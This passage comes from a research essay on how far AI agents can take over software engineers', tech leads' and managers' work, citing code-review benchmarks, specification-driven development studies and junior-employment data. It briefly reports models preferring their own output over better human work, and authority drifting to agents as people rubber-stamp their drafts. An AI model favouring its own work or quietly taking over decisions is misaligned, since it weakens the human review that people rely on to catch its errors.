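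Cotra gives a reason to think long projects could be easier to automate than their length suggests. One person has to debug a failing test, because each step depends on the last, but a team can divide a month-long project into a checkout page, an inventory panel and so on. Few year-long software projects are a single chain of dependent steps, and many are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If every large project could be fully divided this way, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some agents managing others, without needing a 2,000-hour horizon.

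She doubts that it is completely true, since people on large projects also benefit from a sense of the whole that isn't written in any ticket. In her example, dividing a six-month project so cleanly that workers could complete the pieces without that sense might take two months. The November trend reaches two months of work, about 330 hours, around October 2027, and six months of work around April 2028. But dividing the project is a tech lead's work, and no automatic test can show, when the division is finished, whether the pieces are the right ones.

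## Can AI do a tech lead's work?

Besides dividing up projects, a tech lead designs the system, reviews the team's work and often chooses which problem to tackle next. AI is further along on some of these tasks than on others. The evidence is also stronger for some tasks, because researchers can grade an AI's code review against bugs that people later fixed, but they have no similar way to grade a design.

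### How far engineers have moved up

The software writer Martin Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, argues that engineers are shifting to "supervisory engineering", a term he takes from Vella and Blincoe. In October 2024 and again in April 2025, Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional engineers who already used AI tools. The first survey had 158 usable responses and the second had 101, with 95 people answering both. The engineers rated whether AI had increased or decreased the time they spent on each of six tasks.

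By April 2025, most of the engineers surveyed said they spent less time writing code. Reviewing code was the only task that took more time on average, and only slightly more. Design took about as long as before. Vella (2026) points out in *The Middle Loop* that this contradicts the usual assumption that engineers put the time they save into design and architecture.

Between the two surveys, the balance shifted from creating software (designing, writing and refactoring) towards verifying it (reviewing, testing and debugging). Only a fifth of the people who answered both surveys reported doing less creating and more verifying, though this was the most common change. Vella and Blincoe suggest that some of the saved time went into directing the AI and correcting its output, which their list of tasks didn't include.

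These engineers had taken on the checking part of a tech lead's job more than the designing part. The surveys are based on people's impressions, though, and Fowler notes that they ended before models became much better at developing software. He thinks the improvement has sped up the shift.

Records of what developers did are harder to interpret. Awan found longer descriptions and more testing after agents arrived in open-source projects, but developers' coding effort stayed stable, and an engineer who was turning into a tech lead should write less code. The longer descriptions might mean that developers now explain their changes as a lead would, but agents can write long descriptions too. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* reports that in two open-source projects for running AI models, comments per merged change have roughly quadrupled since the early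 AI tools, although the changes are no larger. That looks like more checking, but some of the comments come from bots and the study has no comparison group. The clearest evidence that engineers are moving towards a tech lead's work is still Chen and Stratton's finding that labour at hundreds of firms shifted from coding to review.

### One engineer in place of four

A staff engineer at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank, went much further than the people in the surveys. *One Developer Is All You Need* describes the project, a digital signature service that the bank had planned as six three-week sprints for a team of four. The engineer finished it alone in three sprints in August and September 2025, for about an eighth of the planned staffing cost.

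The engineer used four AI agents. One drafted requirements, and another read the project's nine code repositories and turned the requirements into specifications. The engineer built the business rules with GitHub Copilot, checking each piece of generated code against the specification, and let the agent Devin build the infrastructure on its own. The engineer accepted 90% of the AI's code at first review without changing its structure. Testers found one fault before release, and users found none afterward.

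The size of the saving is uncertain. The bank's earlier teams of four had finished four or five features in four sprints, so at that pace the project's five features would have taken four or five sprints, not six. The effort figures also conflict. The paper describes a drop from 8.93 to 2.2 hours per unit of complexity as a 51% reduction, though that drop is 75%, and elsewhere gives 0.46 hours per unit. The engineer who did the work also collected the data. Even so, one person did work that the bank had meant for four, on a system that had to connect to old services and satisfy regulators.

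Much of the gain came from skipping meetings and handovers. With an agent, it took minutes to settle a question that would have taken days with an architect or a security specialist. The time to finish each piece of work stayed at 15 to 20 days, probably because it depended on test windows and sign-offs.

The engineer had four years' experience of the bank's systems, and the researchers concluded that this knowledge and the quality of the specifications set the limit on what the agents could do. Vague specifications produced unusable code. The most frequent cause of rework was undocumented behaviour in older systems. The researchers don't recommend this arrangement, because a project that only one person understands is at risk when that person leaves. They suspect that two engineers sharing a part-time product strategist would work better.

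### Reviewing code

AI has also started checking code. At the company in *Revised rules of engineering leadership*, the AI tool that wrote a change also does the first review of it, without the information it used to write the code. The engineering leader there thinks a good AI reviewer is faster and more effective than a person on most code.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested how many real bugs AI agents find when they review code. They collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, traced each one to the pull request that introduced it, and asked agents to review that pull request without telling them it contained a bug. An agent succeeded if one of its five most serious comments identified the bug. The tasks included 1,000 from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two private codebases at a large company.

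Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best on the open-source tasks, catching 71.9% of the bugs at about $3 and ten minutes per review. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, caught 47.7%, so the share rose by half in about five months. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they had missed, so an AI reviewer is worth having even on a team with good human reviewers.

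Agents did up to 25.5% worse on the company's private code than on the open-source projects. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. To find the others, a reviewer had to know the project, read other files or run the code. This difference in visibility explains only about a fifth of the performance gap. Agents also missed more bugs in large changes and in changes that were themselves bug fixes, and they sometimes relied on misleading pull request descriptions.

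Developers give similar reasons for AI reviewers' mistakes. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% blamed incorrect comments on the AI's lack of unwritten knowledge about the project, and 28% on its lack of context from code or documents outside the pull request. More than half gave their AI reviewer instructions specific to their team or codebase.

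Yang and colleagues measured how many known bugs agents found, but not how often they objected to good code. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured both in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* They had Claude models review 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. At high effort, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected only 2 of the 35 correct changes and accepted 25 of the 55 wrong ones. At low effort, it accepted 37 of the wrong ones, sometimes with almost no checking.

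Suppose agents submit 100 changes that pass the usual tests and 17 are wrong, which is about the rate for Django. At high effort, Opus 5.5 would reject about nine of the wrong changes and five good ones. It would approve the other 86, of which about eight would be wrong. That might be acceptable for an internal dashboard, but a tech lead whose team handles customers' money would still have to read all 86.

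The true error rate may be lower. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checks, so Opus 5.5 may have been right to accept some of them. The model had also probably seen many of Django's official fixes in training, which may have affected the results. It accepted 71% of the wrong changes when its review drew heavily on memory of those fixes and 46% otherwise, though the difficulty of the changes could explain the difference. Shen and Zhang work for a firm whose tool requires every change to pass an AI review, so they had little reason to make AI reviewers look bad.

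Older AI reviewers did far worse. In Pereira, Sinha and colleagues' *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best systems, using models such as GPT-5.2, found only about a third of 174 known defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful. Developers who judge a tool by the usefulness of its comments could easily overlook how many defects it misses. The share of comments marked as resolved can also mislead. One company reported resolving 73.8% of its AI reviewer's comments, but *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) warns that closing a comment doesn't prove that anyone fixed the problem.

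Anthropic estimates that having its AI reviewer check every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Its engineers had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third would have been a real gain, but the reviewer would also have missed the rest.

### Designing the system

Nobody can judge a design on the day a lead chooses it, so most of the evidence about AI's designs is indirect. Some of it concerns maintainability, meaning how easily other engineers can understand the code and build on it. Anthropic, which has an interest in a favorable answer, reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all of them agree. In Vella and Blincoe's surveys, the share of engineers whose main worry about AI tools was maintainability rose from 3% to 19% in six months.

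Code reviews give a more direct comparison. Yang and colleagues found that people were much better than agents at spotting maintainability problems, while agents did better on reliability and severe bugs. For example, an agent may well notice that a refund is a cent short, but it is less likely to point out that the refund code will be hard to extend when the shop adds gift cards.

At the company in *Revised rules of engineering leadership*, people make the design decisions and AI helps carry them out. When the company replaced its assorted ways of storing settings with two, one engineer cleaned up the architecture, another built a model example, and others copied it across the codebase. The work took less than three months, and the engineering leader thinks it might once have taken many people years. In another case, AI tools suggested reasonable fixes for a problem on the live system, but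 all were wrong. The system wasn't recording the data needed to solve the problem, so the right first step was to start recording it.

The leader also describes several architecture disputes that only an executive could settle, since each choice affected every team differently. He now makes such decisions constantly, because agents carry them out quickly. Design documents never led to anything when people handed them to other teams instead of doing the work themselves, and the bad ones misled the AI tools that read them.

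Design could matter less if code is quick to replace. If agents can rewrite the checkout page in a day, a poor design for it sets the shop back only a day. Chad Fowler, whom Martin Fowler quotes, thinks engineers should now build systems out of components they can safely replace. Someone still has to decide where one component ends and the next begins. Some decisions also outlast the code. If the shop has three years of orders stored in a format that allows only one card per order, regenerating the code doesn't convert those orders or update the accounting system that reads them.

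### Dividing the work among agents

Agents at Anthropic can now delegate hours of work to other agents, much as a tech lead does with engineers. In code review, though, adding agents has brought only a small gain. Yang and colleagues compared a single reviewer with set-ups in which a lead agent merged several independent reviews or sent other agents to investigate different questions. Using several agents improved bug detection by 4.7% and cost about five and a half times as much. Telling a single agent to explore more thoroughly improved it by 5.8% and cost 10% more.

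A single pull request has little work to divide, so several agents could help more on a large project. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak model's own performance, and 100% matched the strong model's performance when it learned from correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. For example, if the weak model got 60% of answers right and the strong model trained on correct answers got 80%, the researchers would have brought the strong model to about 65% and the agents to about 79%.

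The agents designed all the experiments, ran them in parallel and shared what they found. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models. The agents also had a big advantage over a software team, because they could see from a score after each experiment whether they were making progress. On the split-payment project, two agents could each finish their half and pass their own tests, but still have made different assumptions about when to charge the second card.

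At Itaú, the engineer decided which modules an agent could build alone, and learned how to choose them during the first sprint by seeing where the agents' output needed correcting. Managing agents also gets harder as their number grows. On Yegge's eight-level ladder, which Fowler reproduces, people who manage ten or more agents by hand are starting to reach the limit, and the next level is to build software that manages the agents.

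People who run that many agents often merge code that no colleague has reviewed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source code from 224 organisations that work on AI. A second person formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but less than 30% of the changes from people running fleets of agents. Overall, changes made with AI were reviewed somewhat less often than other changes, but the gap disappeared once the analysis adjusted for each contributor's output, so a few heavy users probably account for most of it.

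### Choosing what to pursue

A tech lead also decides what to try next when the answer isn't obvious. Anthropic tested whether Claude could do this better than its own researchers. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers used Claude Code to investigate open questions, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It gave several Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked them to propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the AI or the researcher had made the better choice.

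Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the 64% is a win rate against known mistakes. In a real session, nobody would point out which decisions matter, so the model would also have to notice that the work was going off course. The test is more useful for comparing models than for comparing AI with people, and Claude improved quickly on it.

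Epoch AI tests something closer to a whole job. It gives models work its own staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and people grade the results by the standard they apply to colleagues. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026), the leading models averaged 65%. In an earlier attempt, in February, AI failed every task one senior researcher gave it from his own job.

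In Hong's November test, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 about 82%, but no model met Epoch's full standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would be a serious fault in a tech lead who reviews other people's designs.

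A model can meet 82% of requirements on average and still not complete a single task, because a task usually has many requirements. If a model has a 90% chance of meeting each of 20 independent requirements, it meets all 20 only 12% of the time. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports this pattern on tasks that take people several weeks and involve thousands of scattered emails, messages and data files. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, but it met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met half of the requirements.

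The scores differ so much mainly because the tests leave different amounts of the work to the AI. In Anthropic's test of next steps, someone had already found the point where a poor choice was made, and the model only had to improve on it. In the experiment with weak and strong models, the agents could try many ideas and keep the ones that scored well, so they didn't need to know in advance which were good. Epoch's tasks require the model to gather the background itself, decide what matters and recognise when the work is good enough.

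Anthropic argues that weak judgment may not hold AI back much. It says most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is good at this work. Even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, each researcher could direct far more work. The argument is strongest where trying things takes little effort and the result is clear. Agents could build both of the shop's candidate designs for split payments in a few days and measure which runs faster. They could not learn this way whether the shop will want gift cards next year, because that depends on its customers and plans.

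### What a lead can hand over

Engineers have moved mostly into checking, and checking is also the part of a tech lead's job where AI already finds problems that people miss. AI could therefore soon take over some of that checking, while people keep design and the choice of problems for longer. In December 2026, a tech lead on the split-payment project could divide the work with AI roughly as follows.

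| Task | What AI does now | What the lead still does |
|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs in a change | Does the first review of every change | Reads the changes that affect customers' money |
| Applying a settled design across the codebase | Does most of the work, with one engineer supervising | Sets the pattern and checks the result |
| Drafting specifications | Drafts them under supervision | Adds the rules that nobody has written down |
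| Running several agents at once | Does the separate tasks under supervision | Decides where to divide the work and whether the parts fit |
| Finding out why refunds are a cent short | Often finds the cause, under supervision | Notices when the search has gone off course |
| Judging whether code will be easy to change | Does it worse than people | Reviews the structure of the code |
| Choosing between designs, or between projects | Does it poorly, or nobody has tested it well | Decides |

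## Will deciding what to build stay with people?

In the last stage of the prediction, people only say what they want built. A product manager at the online shop would describe split payments, and AI would design, write, check and release the feature. Since the 1950s, programmers have hoped to describe programs instead of writing them. Each attempt has made part of the work easier, but programmers have still had to do the rest.

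### Earlier attempts

A committee designed COBOL, a language for business software, in 1959. Its statements read like English ("ADD TAX TO PRICE"), partly so that managers who couldn't program could follow them. It became hugely popular, but programmers still wrote it. The "fourth-generation" languages of the 1970s and 1980s were more ambitious. In SQL, which many people count among them, a user describes the data they want, such as every order over $100 last month, and the database works out how to find it. SQL worked very well for looking things up, but programmers still had to build the systems around the database. Amazon now sells a tool for building software from descriptions and places it in this tradition. Marc Brooker's *Kiro and the future of AI spec-driven software development* calls the early languages a revolution in programmers' productivity.

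In *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Fred Brooks (1986) explained why such tools would keep falling short of their promise. He divided the difficulties of software into essential ones, which come from the software itself, and accidental ones, which come from the tools. Working out that a refund must go back to two cards is an essential difficulty, while telling an old machine where in its memory to keep the two amounts is an accidental one. Most observers credited high-level languages with making programmers at least five times as productive by removing much of the accidental work. But removing the rest could make programmers ten times as productive only if accidental work still took more than nine-tenths of their time, and Brooks doubted that it did.

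He thought the hardest part was deciding exactly what to build. Clients usually haven't thought about their problem in enough detail, and he believed nobody could specify a modern product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it. So he recommended building quick prototypes, showing them to the client and developing the software from there.

Brooks was sceptical of two more ambitious ideas for the same reason. The first was "automatic programming", which would generate a program from a statement of the problem and which people had been writing about for almost 40 years. He accepted that it worked for tasks such as sorting, where a few parameters describe the problem and programmers know which method suits each case, but ordinary software rarely meets those conditions. The second was formal specification, in which engineers describe the required behaviour mathematically and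 prove that the program matches it. This took so much labour that engineers had verified only a few substantial programs. AI can reduce that labour, but Brooks's other objection still applies. Even a perfect proof shows only that the program meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong.

Later research supports his view of how much this matters. *SLR-Eval* (Hamblin, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 109 of 228 companies ranked incomplete or hidden requirements among their five most important requirements problems. It also cites a study of one type of failure in systems that run across many computers, in which failures caused by design flaws took an average of 205 days to resolve, compared with 81 days for those caused by coding flaws.

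Brooks's argument is about which work is hard, though, and doesn't show that only people can do that work. Much of the AI he dismissed in 1986 applied rules that researchers had collected from experts. Today's models can both question a client and build the prototype.

### The gaps in one instruction

Suppose the shop's owner tells an agent, "Let customers cancel an order." The agent has to settle at least these questions, even if no one else answers them.

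| Open question | What an agent might assume | Why the shop might want something else |
|---|---|---|
| Until when can a customer cancel? | Until the parcel leaves | The warehouse can't stop a parcel once packing starts |
| Can they cancel one item out of three? | No, only the whole order | Most customers who ask want to drop one item |
| Does the refund include delivery? | Yes | The rules differ between countries |
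| If two cards paid, which gets the money? | Each in proportion | The bank charges a fee for every refund |
| Does a discount code become valid again? | No | Marketing has promised that it does |
| What about a mug with the customer's name on it? | Same as anything else | The supplier has already printed it |

The assumptions are reasonable, and a small shop might accept all of them. But answering every question precisely enough to leave the agent no choice would mean writing something close to a program. For instance, "Refund each card in proportion to what it paid, round down, and add any odd cent to the card charged first" is already a short algorithm in English.

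The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez makes this argument in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026). Her example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that manages coding agents. OpenAI published a specification from which anyone's agent could supposedly build its own version. The specification is a sixth as long as OpenAI's program and includes formulas, a database layout written out in prose, and some code. Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony in the language Haskell. The result had several bugs, and even after the error messages were gone, it made no progress on a test ticket asking for an empty code repository.

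This was a single attempt in March 2026 in a less common language, and newer models might do better. The specification's length is also slight evidence against her view, since a text a sixth as long as the program must leave a good deal to the agent. Her other example, YAML, covers more cases. This common format for configuration files has an extremely detailed specification and an official set of tests, yet most programs that implement it still don't fully conform.

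Defenders of specifications reply that nobody has to write everything down, since a competent programmer can already search a list of orders, and so can a model. In a reply to Gonzalez, freeCodeCamp argues that a specification is meant to bring out decisions that the agent would otherwise make unseen, not to replace code. Some people would write even less, giving the model a rough goal and fixing whatever comes back. Stack Overflow's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* (2026) describes this view but objects that it hides the work of repeatedly reviewing, clarifying and retesting.

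Correcting a working version is close to what Brooks recommended, and AI has made working versions much cheaper to build. This approach works best for faults people can see. The owner would notice a missing cancel button in the first minute, but might not learn that customers were losing their discount codes until the customers complained. Brooks noted that prototypes usually handle the main path and ignore the exceptions, and most of the questions in the table are about exceptions.

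It therefore matters whether the agent asks the right questions. Suppose an instruction leaves twelve questions open. The agent guesses correctly what the shop wants 98% of the time on each of nine obvious questions, and 60% of the time on each of three that depend on the shop. If the guesses are independent, the agent gets all twelve right only 18% of the time. If it asks about just those three and gets correct answers, that rises to 83%.

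### Specification-driven development

Since 2025 many developers have centred their work with agents on a written description of what the software should do. In this approach, called specification-driven development, a developer and an agent first write the description, often with a plan and a list of tasks, and the agent then writes the code from it. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) found that the definition was still unsettled. According to Conffab's summary of the article, some teams write a specification only for the task at hand, while others keep it for later changes to the same feature. In the most ambitious version, people edit only the specification and never touch the code, which is nearly the predicted end point. GitHub's documentation for its own tool, quoted in Architecture & Governance's *Spec-Driven Development is Better With Core Architecture*, describes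 a world in which "maintaining software means evolving specifications".

According to another summary of the article, Böckeler compares that version to model-driven development, an earlier approach that failed, in which engineers drew formal models of a system and tools generated the code. Language models are less rigid than those tools, but they can produce different programs from the same text.

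Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found specification files in more than 73,000 public GitHub projects, almost all of them begun in 2025 or later. They also interviewed 21 practitioners and read Reddit discussions. Toolmakers mostly advise people to specify what the software should do and not how to build it, but an estimated 77.6% of specifications in active, popular projects also said how to build it, often down to the names of functions. This fits Gonzalez's view that precise specifications turn into code. Some users added the detail because they didn't trust the agent with a hard task, so they may need less of it as models improve. Others were describing internal systems that the agent had no information about.

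Most of the practitioners said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this from the effect of better models. One team on Reddit found that working from specifications typically used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that companies charge for) as plain prompting and took about twice as long, and the team couldn't prove that the code was better. Some people said that drafting a specification with an agent helped them work out what they wanted. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come more from a person thinking the goal through than from the agent having the document. They propose testing this by having some developers write a specification and then withhold it from the agent.

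The measured benefits of better specifications are modest so far. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) scored the specifications of 114 open-source projects against an international requirements standard. In the top third, 11.8% of commits fixed bugs, compared with 20.4% in the bottom third. But the top third also had a median of 12.5 contributors against 3, so good specifications may just reflect bigger, better-run projects. *CodeSpec* (2026) was more controlled, comparing agents built on the same model. On 200 feature-building tasks, the agent using specifications that a computer can run had a pass rate of 49.9%, compared with 46.1% for the best of four other agents, and the margins of error overlap. It completed 28 of the features, and that other agent completed 26.

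Whether or not the method improves quality, it has already changed who writes requirements. Interviewees said that agents drafted most of the specifications, while people explained what they wanted and corrected the drafts. Most users of the tools read only part of the drafts or had another agent review them. If the same agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can end up in all three.

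### Do agents ask the right questions?

The best test of whether AI can find out what a client wants is *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It has 100 software tasks based on jobs from Upwork, a website where companies hire freelancers. Each job had paid at least $4,000. An agent gets an incomplete request and questions a simulated client, played by another AI that has the full requirements. The agent then builds the software without further help, and succeeds only if the result passes every acceptance test. In a hypothetical job, for example, the agent would need to find out which cancellations qualify for a refund.

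OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed the most jobs, at 67%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 63%. Li and colleagues also tested two weaker models with different amounts of information.

| Model | No questions allowed | Questions allowed | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

When the agents asked no questions, they almost always failed, so sensible assumptions were not enough on jobs of this size. Asking recovered between half and two-thirds of the loss. Other failures came from misunderstanding. When Li and colleagues quizzed the agents afterwards, the agents gave wrong answers on 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained, depending on the model.

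Real clients are harder to question. The simulated one had a complete list of requirements and never changed its mind, and a second AI checked its replies. Brooks argued that no such list exists at the start. In the original Upwork conversations, on average about 31% of the requirements missing from a client's first request came up after the first quarter of the conversation. Li and colleagues also left out design-oriented jobs that were hard to grade objectively.

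The agents in this test had instructions to ask about missing details. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that models often miss necessary questions when they decide for themselves whether to ask. An older method had a model write several programs from the same request and ask about the differences, but it asked many unnecessary questions. *CONTRA* proposes writing programs for different possible answers to a question and asking only if the programs behave differently. For the cancellation feature, an agent would build one version that refunds delivery and one that doesn't, see that customers get different amounts, and ask the owner. It would not ask about two ways of storing the same refund. With all four models tested, this method best balanced asking useful questions and avoiding unnecessary ones, though the tests used programming exercises, not clients.

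### Choosing proposals and finding their flaws

A manager also has to choose between plans that other people propose. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer (2025) tested this using more than 1,400 freelance tasks from Upwork, which had paid out over $1 million. In some tasks, a model had to fix or build something. In the "manager" tasks, it had to pick the best of several technical proposals and was graded against the original manager's choice. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading models then, succeeded on 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the manager tasks.

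These figures are only weak evidence against the predicted order, even though the model did better at the more senior work, because picking from a list is easier than it sounds. A random guess among four proposals would be right a quarter of the time, whereas random code practically never passes a test. Someone had also already written the proposals, so the model didn't have to work out what was possible or decide whether the job was worth doing.

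Hamblin and colleagues set a harder test. They gave agents 58 design proposals for large open-source systems such as Linux and Kubernetes (which runs programs across many computers) and asked them to find the flaws and suggest changes. They graded the responses against objections the projects' own experts had raised. The best of 23 agents, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.447 out of 1, and every agent missed the same 35.6% of the experts' points. Agents were worst at noticing what a proposal had left out. They averaged 11.1% on scope, rationale and high-level decisions, while Opus 5.5 reached 65% on whether a change would work with existing versions.

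One Kubernetes proposal would have let each application decide how long it could hold scarce processors while it waited for more. The experts objected that administrators, not applications, control shared resources in Kubernetes. Spotting this flaw requires knowing who is supposed to control those resources, which the code alone may not show. Agents spent only 6% to 16% of their steps reading past design discussions, where such reasons are often recorded.

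The score exaggerates the gap between an agent and a single person. An average discussion had 94 comments from 15 reviewers, and any one reviewer would probably also have scored well below 1. Agents also got no credit for valid objections that the experts hadn't made. But progress on other tests doesn't show that the gap is closing. Of the 26 software benchmarks that companies used when they released 39 leading models between October 2025 and October 2026, 24 gave the model a specification and assumed it was correct. On one of the best-known benchmarks, the top score rose from 4.4% to 97% in about three years.

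### Is every engineer now a manager?

In 2026 engineers debated whether agents had turned all of them into managers. Those who think so point out that an engineer with several agents has to follow many tasks at once, explain what is wrong with the agents' work, and answer for the result, as a manager does. Companies also increasingly expect engineers to think about customers and help decide what to build.

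Others reply that the bottleneck is specification, which requires understanding the business. They think agents can take over much of the work of managing agents too. Much of the knowledge about the business isn't written down, and it tends to come out when a developer asks about a special case that nobody in the business had considered. Another objection is that managing agents involves only the technical part of a manager's job. A company can start and stop agents at will, so it doesn't have to hire them, keep them or plan their careers.

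Both sides agree that the work has shifted towards deciding what to build. O'Reilly's *The right amount of spec for agentic development*, which Stack Overflow republished, adds that teams used to find missing requirements as they worked. A tester would come across a case nobody had described, or a senior engineer would explain, over several meetings, requirements he had kept in his head. An agent that builds the whole feature in an hour skips those meetings, so the requirements that would have come up in them may be missed.

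Andrew Ng's *AI-Native Software Development Needs Generalists* reports that some teams are moving from eight engineers per product manager towards one, because engineers now build faster than product managers can decide. Communication between the two then becomes the bottleneck, so the fastest teams Ng sees have engineers who make product decisions themselves. This is one experienced observer's view of small teams, not a survey. Adventures in Nodeland's *Software Engineering Splits in Three* (2026) describes a much larger organisation, a regional bank that spent months unable to decide whether to build or buy a system for checking payments. Faster coding would not have sped up that decision. During those months, an unnoticed error delayed thousands of transactions and led to a $2 million fine.

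Knowledge in people's heads is also a weaker barrier than it seems. An agent can interview the warehouse manager, read the support tickets and sit in on meetings, and the Upwork results show that asking questions recovers much of what a request leaves out. An agent will struggle more with knowledge that people don't realise they have until they see the wrong result, the problem Brooks wanted prototypes to solve.

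### Authority and accountability

The clerical part of an engineering manager's job, such as tracking and reporting, should be easier to automate than the authority to decide. An agent can help with planning by estimating the revenue from split payments and from the new search page, but someone still has to choose between them.

A person has to explain a decision about what to build and bear the consequences if it goes wrong. One of the people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed complained that there was no way to hold an AI accountable. Their study also gives an example of a question that only someone with authority can settle. If a specification limits logins to 30 minutes but the code allows 60, a check can find the mismatch but can't determine which is wrong. The agent may have made a mistake, or someone may have deliberately changed the limit and forgotten to update the specification.

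Trust is a separate obstacle. An engineer might tell a manager that she is thinking of leaving, or that a colleague is struggling, because she has seen how that manager handles such things. She may be less willing to tell a system that could pass everything on to the company.

There is a good case that even these limits are temporary. Accountability requires a person somewhere, but not one for every team. Companies already let software refuse payments without a manager's approval, and they remain accountable for the result. People may also come to trust an AI with a long enough record of good decisions, and a manager who overruled it would then have to explain why.

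Authority can also pass to AI without anyone deciding that it should. At the customer-support software company He and colleagues studied, people increasingly approved code without comment within months of a push for more output. Most users of specification tools already skim the documents that agents write for them. The shop's product manager could go on approving every requirement for years while the agent that drafted them made nearly all the choices.

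The most durable part of the job is wanting something. If the owner lets customers cancel late because she thinks it's fair, data couldn't show an agent that she is wrong to want that. The agent could learn to predict her choices and she could let it make them, but she could also change her mind and overrule it. That would keep a role for the owner and perhaps a few people she trusts, but it wouldn't protect the product and engineering managers who now turn her wishes into plans.

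## Have jobs changed in the predicted order?

If AI takes over software work in the predicted order, companies should first need fewer entry-level engineers, then fewer senior engineers and tech leads, then fewer managers, while demand grows for people who can specify what to build. So far, entry-level jobs have shrunk and experienced engineers have done well, which fits the first stage. But companies began cutting managers before coding agents existed.

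### Young developers

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for about one in six American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses ADP's records to compare people of the same age in different occupations. It ranks more than 730 occupations by how much of the work a language model could speed up, sorts them into five groups and follows employment in each from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Software developers are in the highest-ranked group.

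Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses data through June 2026. By then, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grown about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from a 15% gap a year earlier. More experienced workers had no comparable gap.

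Software developers follow the same pattern. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports a 20% fall in young developers' employment. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the payroll results monthly, shows modest declines in employment for developers slightly older than 25 and growth for the remaining age groups. Employment among those aged 41 to 49 has risen by more than 20% since November 2022.

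These figures group workers by age, not rank, and nearly everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 had left that age group by June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. So a developer who started in the 2021 hiring boom has probably kept a job and now counts towards an older group, while fewer graduates have been hired since.

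The payroll sample also leaves out new companies, where an entry-level engineer might now be more likely to find work, because it covers 25,000 firms that used ADP throughout a five-year period. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and it is larger than the gap in national surveys. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, an earlier update that used the broadest set of controls found statistically significant declines only from 2024, and other causes probably explain the declines before then.

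Other sources agree that starting a career in software has become harder. *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a finding by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and the nonprofit Girls Who Code that US postings for beginner developers fell 27% in four years. Part of that fall is a return to normal, because the period began near the peak of the boom. In South Korea, large technology companies have mostly stopped open recruitment of junior engineers and now hire experienced people as they need them, according to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026).

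### Firms that adopted AI

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is a more direct test than comparing occupations. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger counted US firms as adopters if they advertised for people to integrate generative AI into the business. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), junior employment fell sharply at these firms compared with others, while senior employment barely changed. Adopters also increasingly removed the tasks that AI can do from their adverts for junior jobs. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) attributes the fall in junior employment mainly to slower hiring, as in the payroll data.

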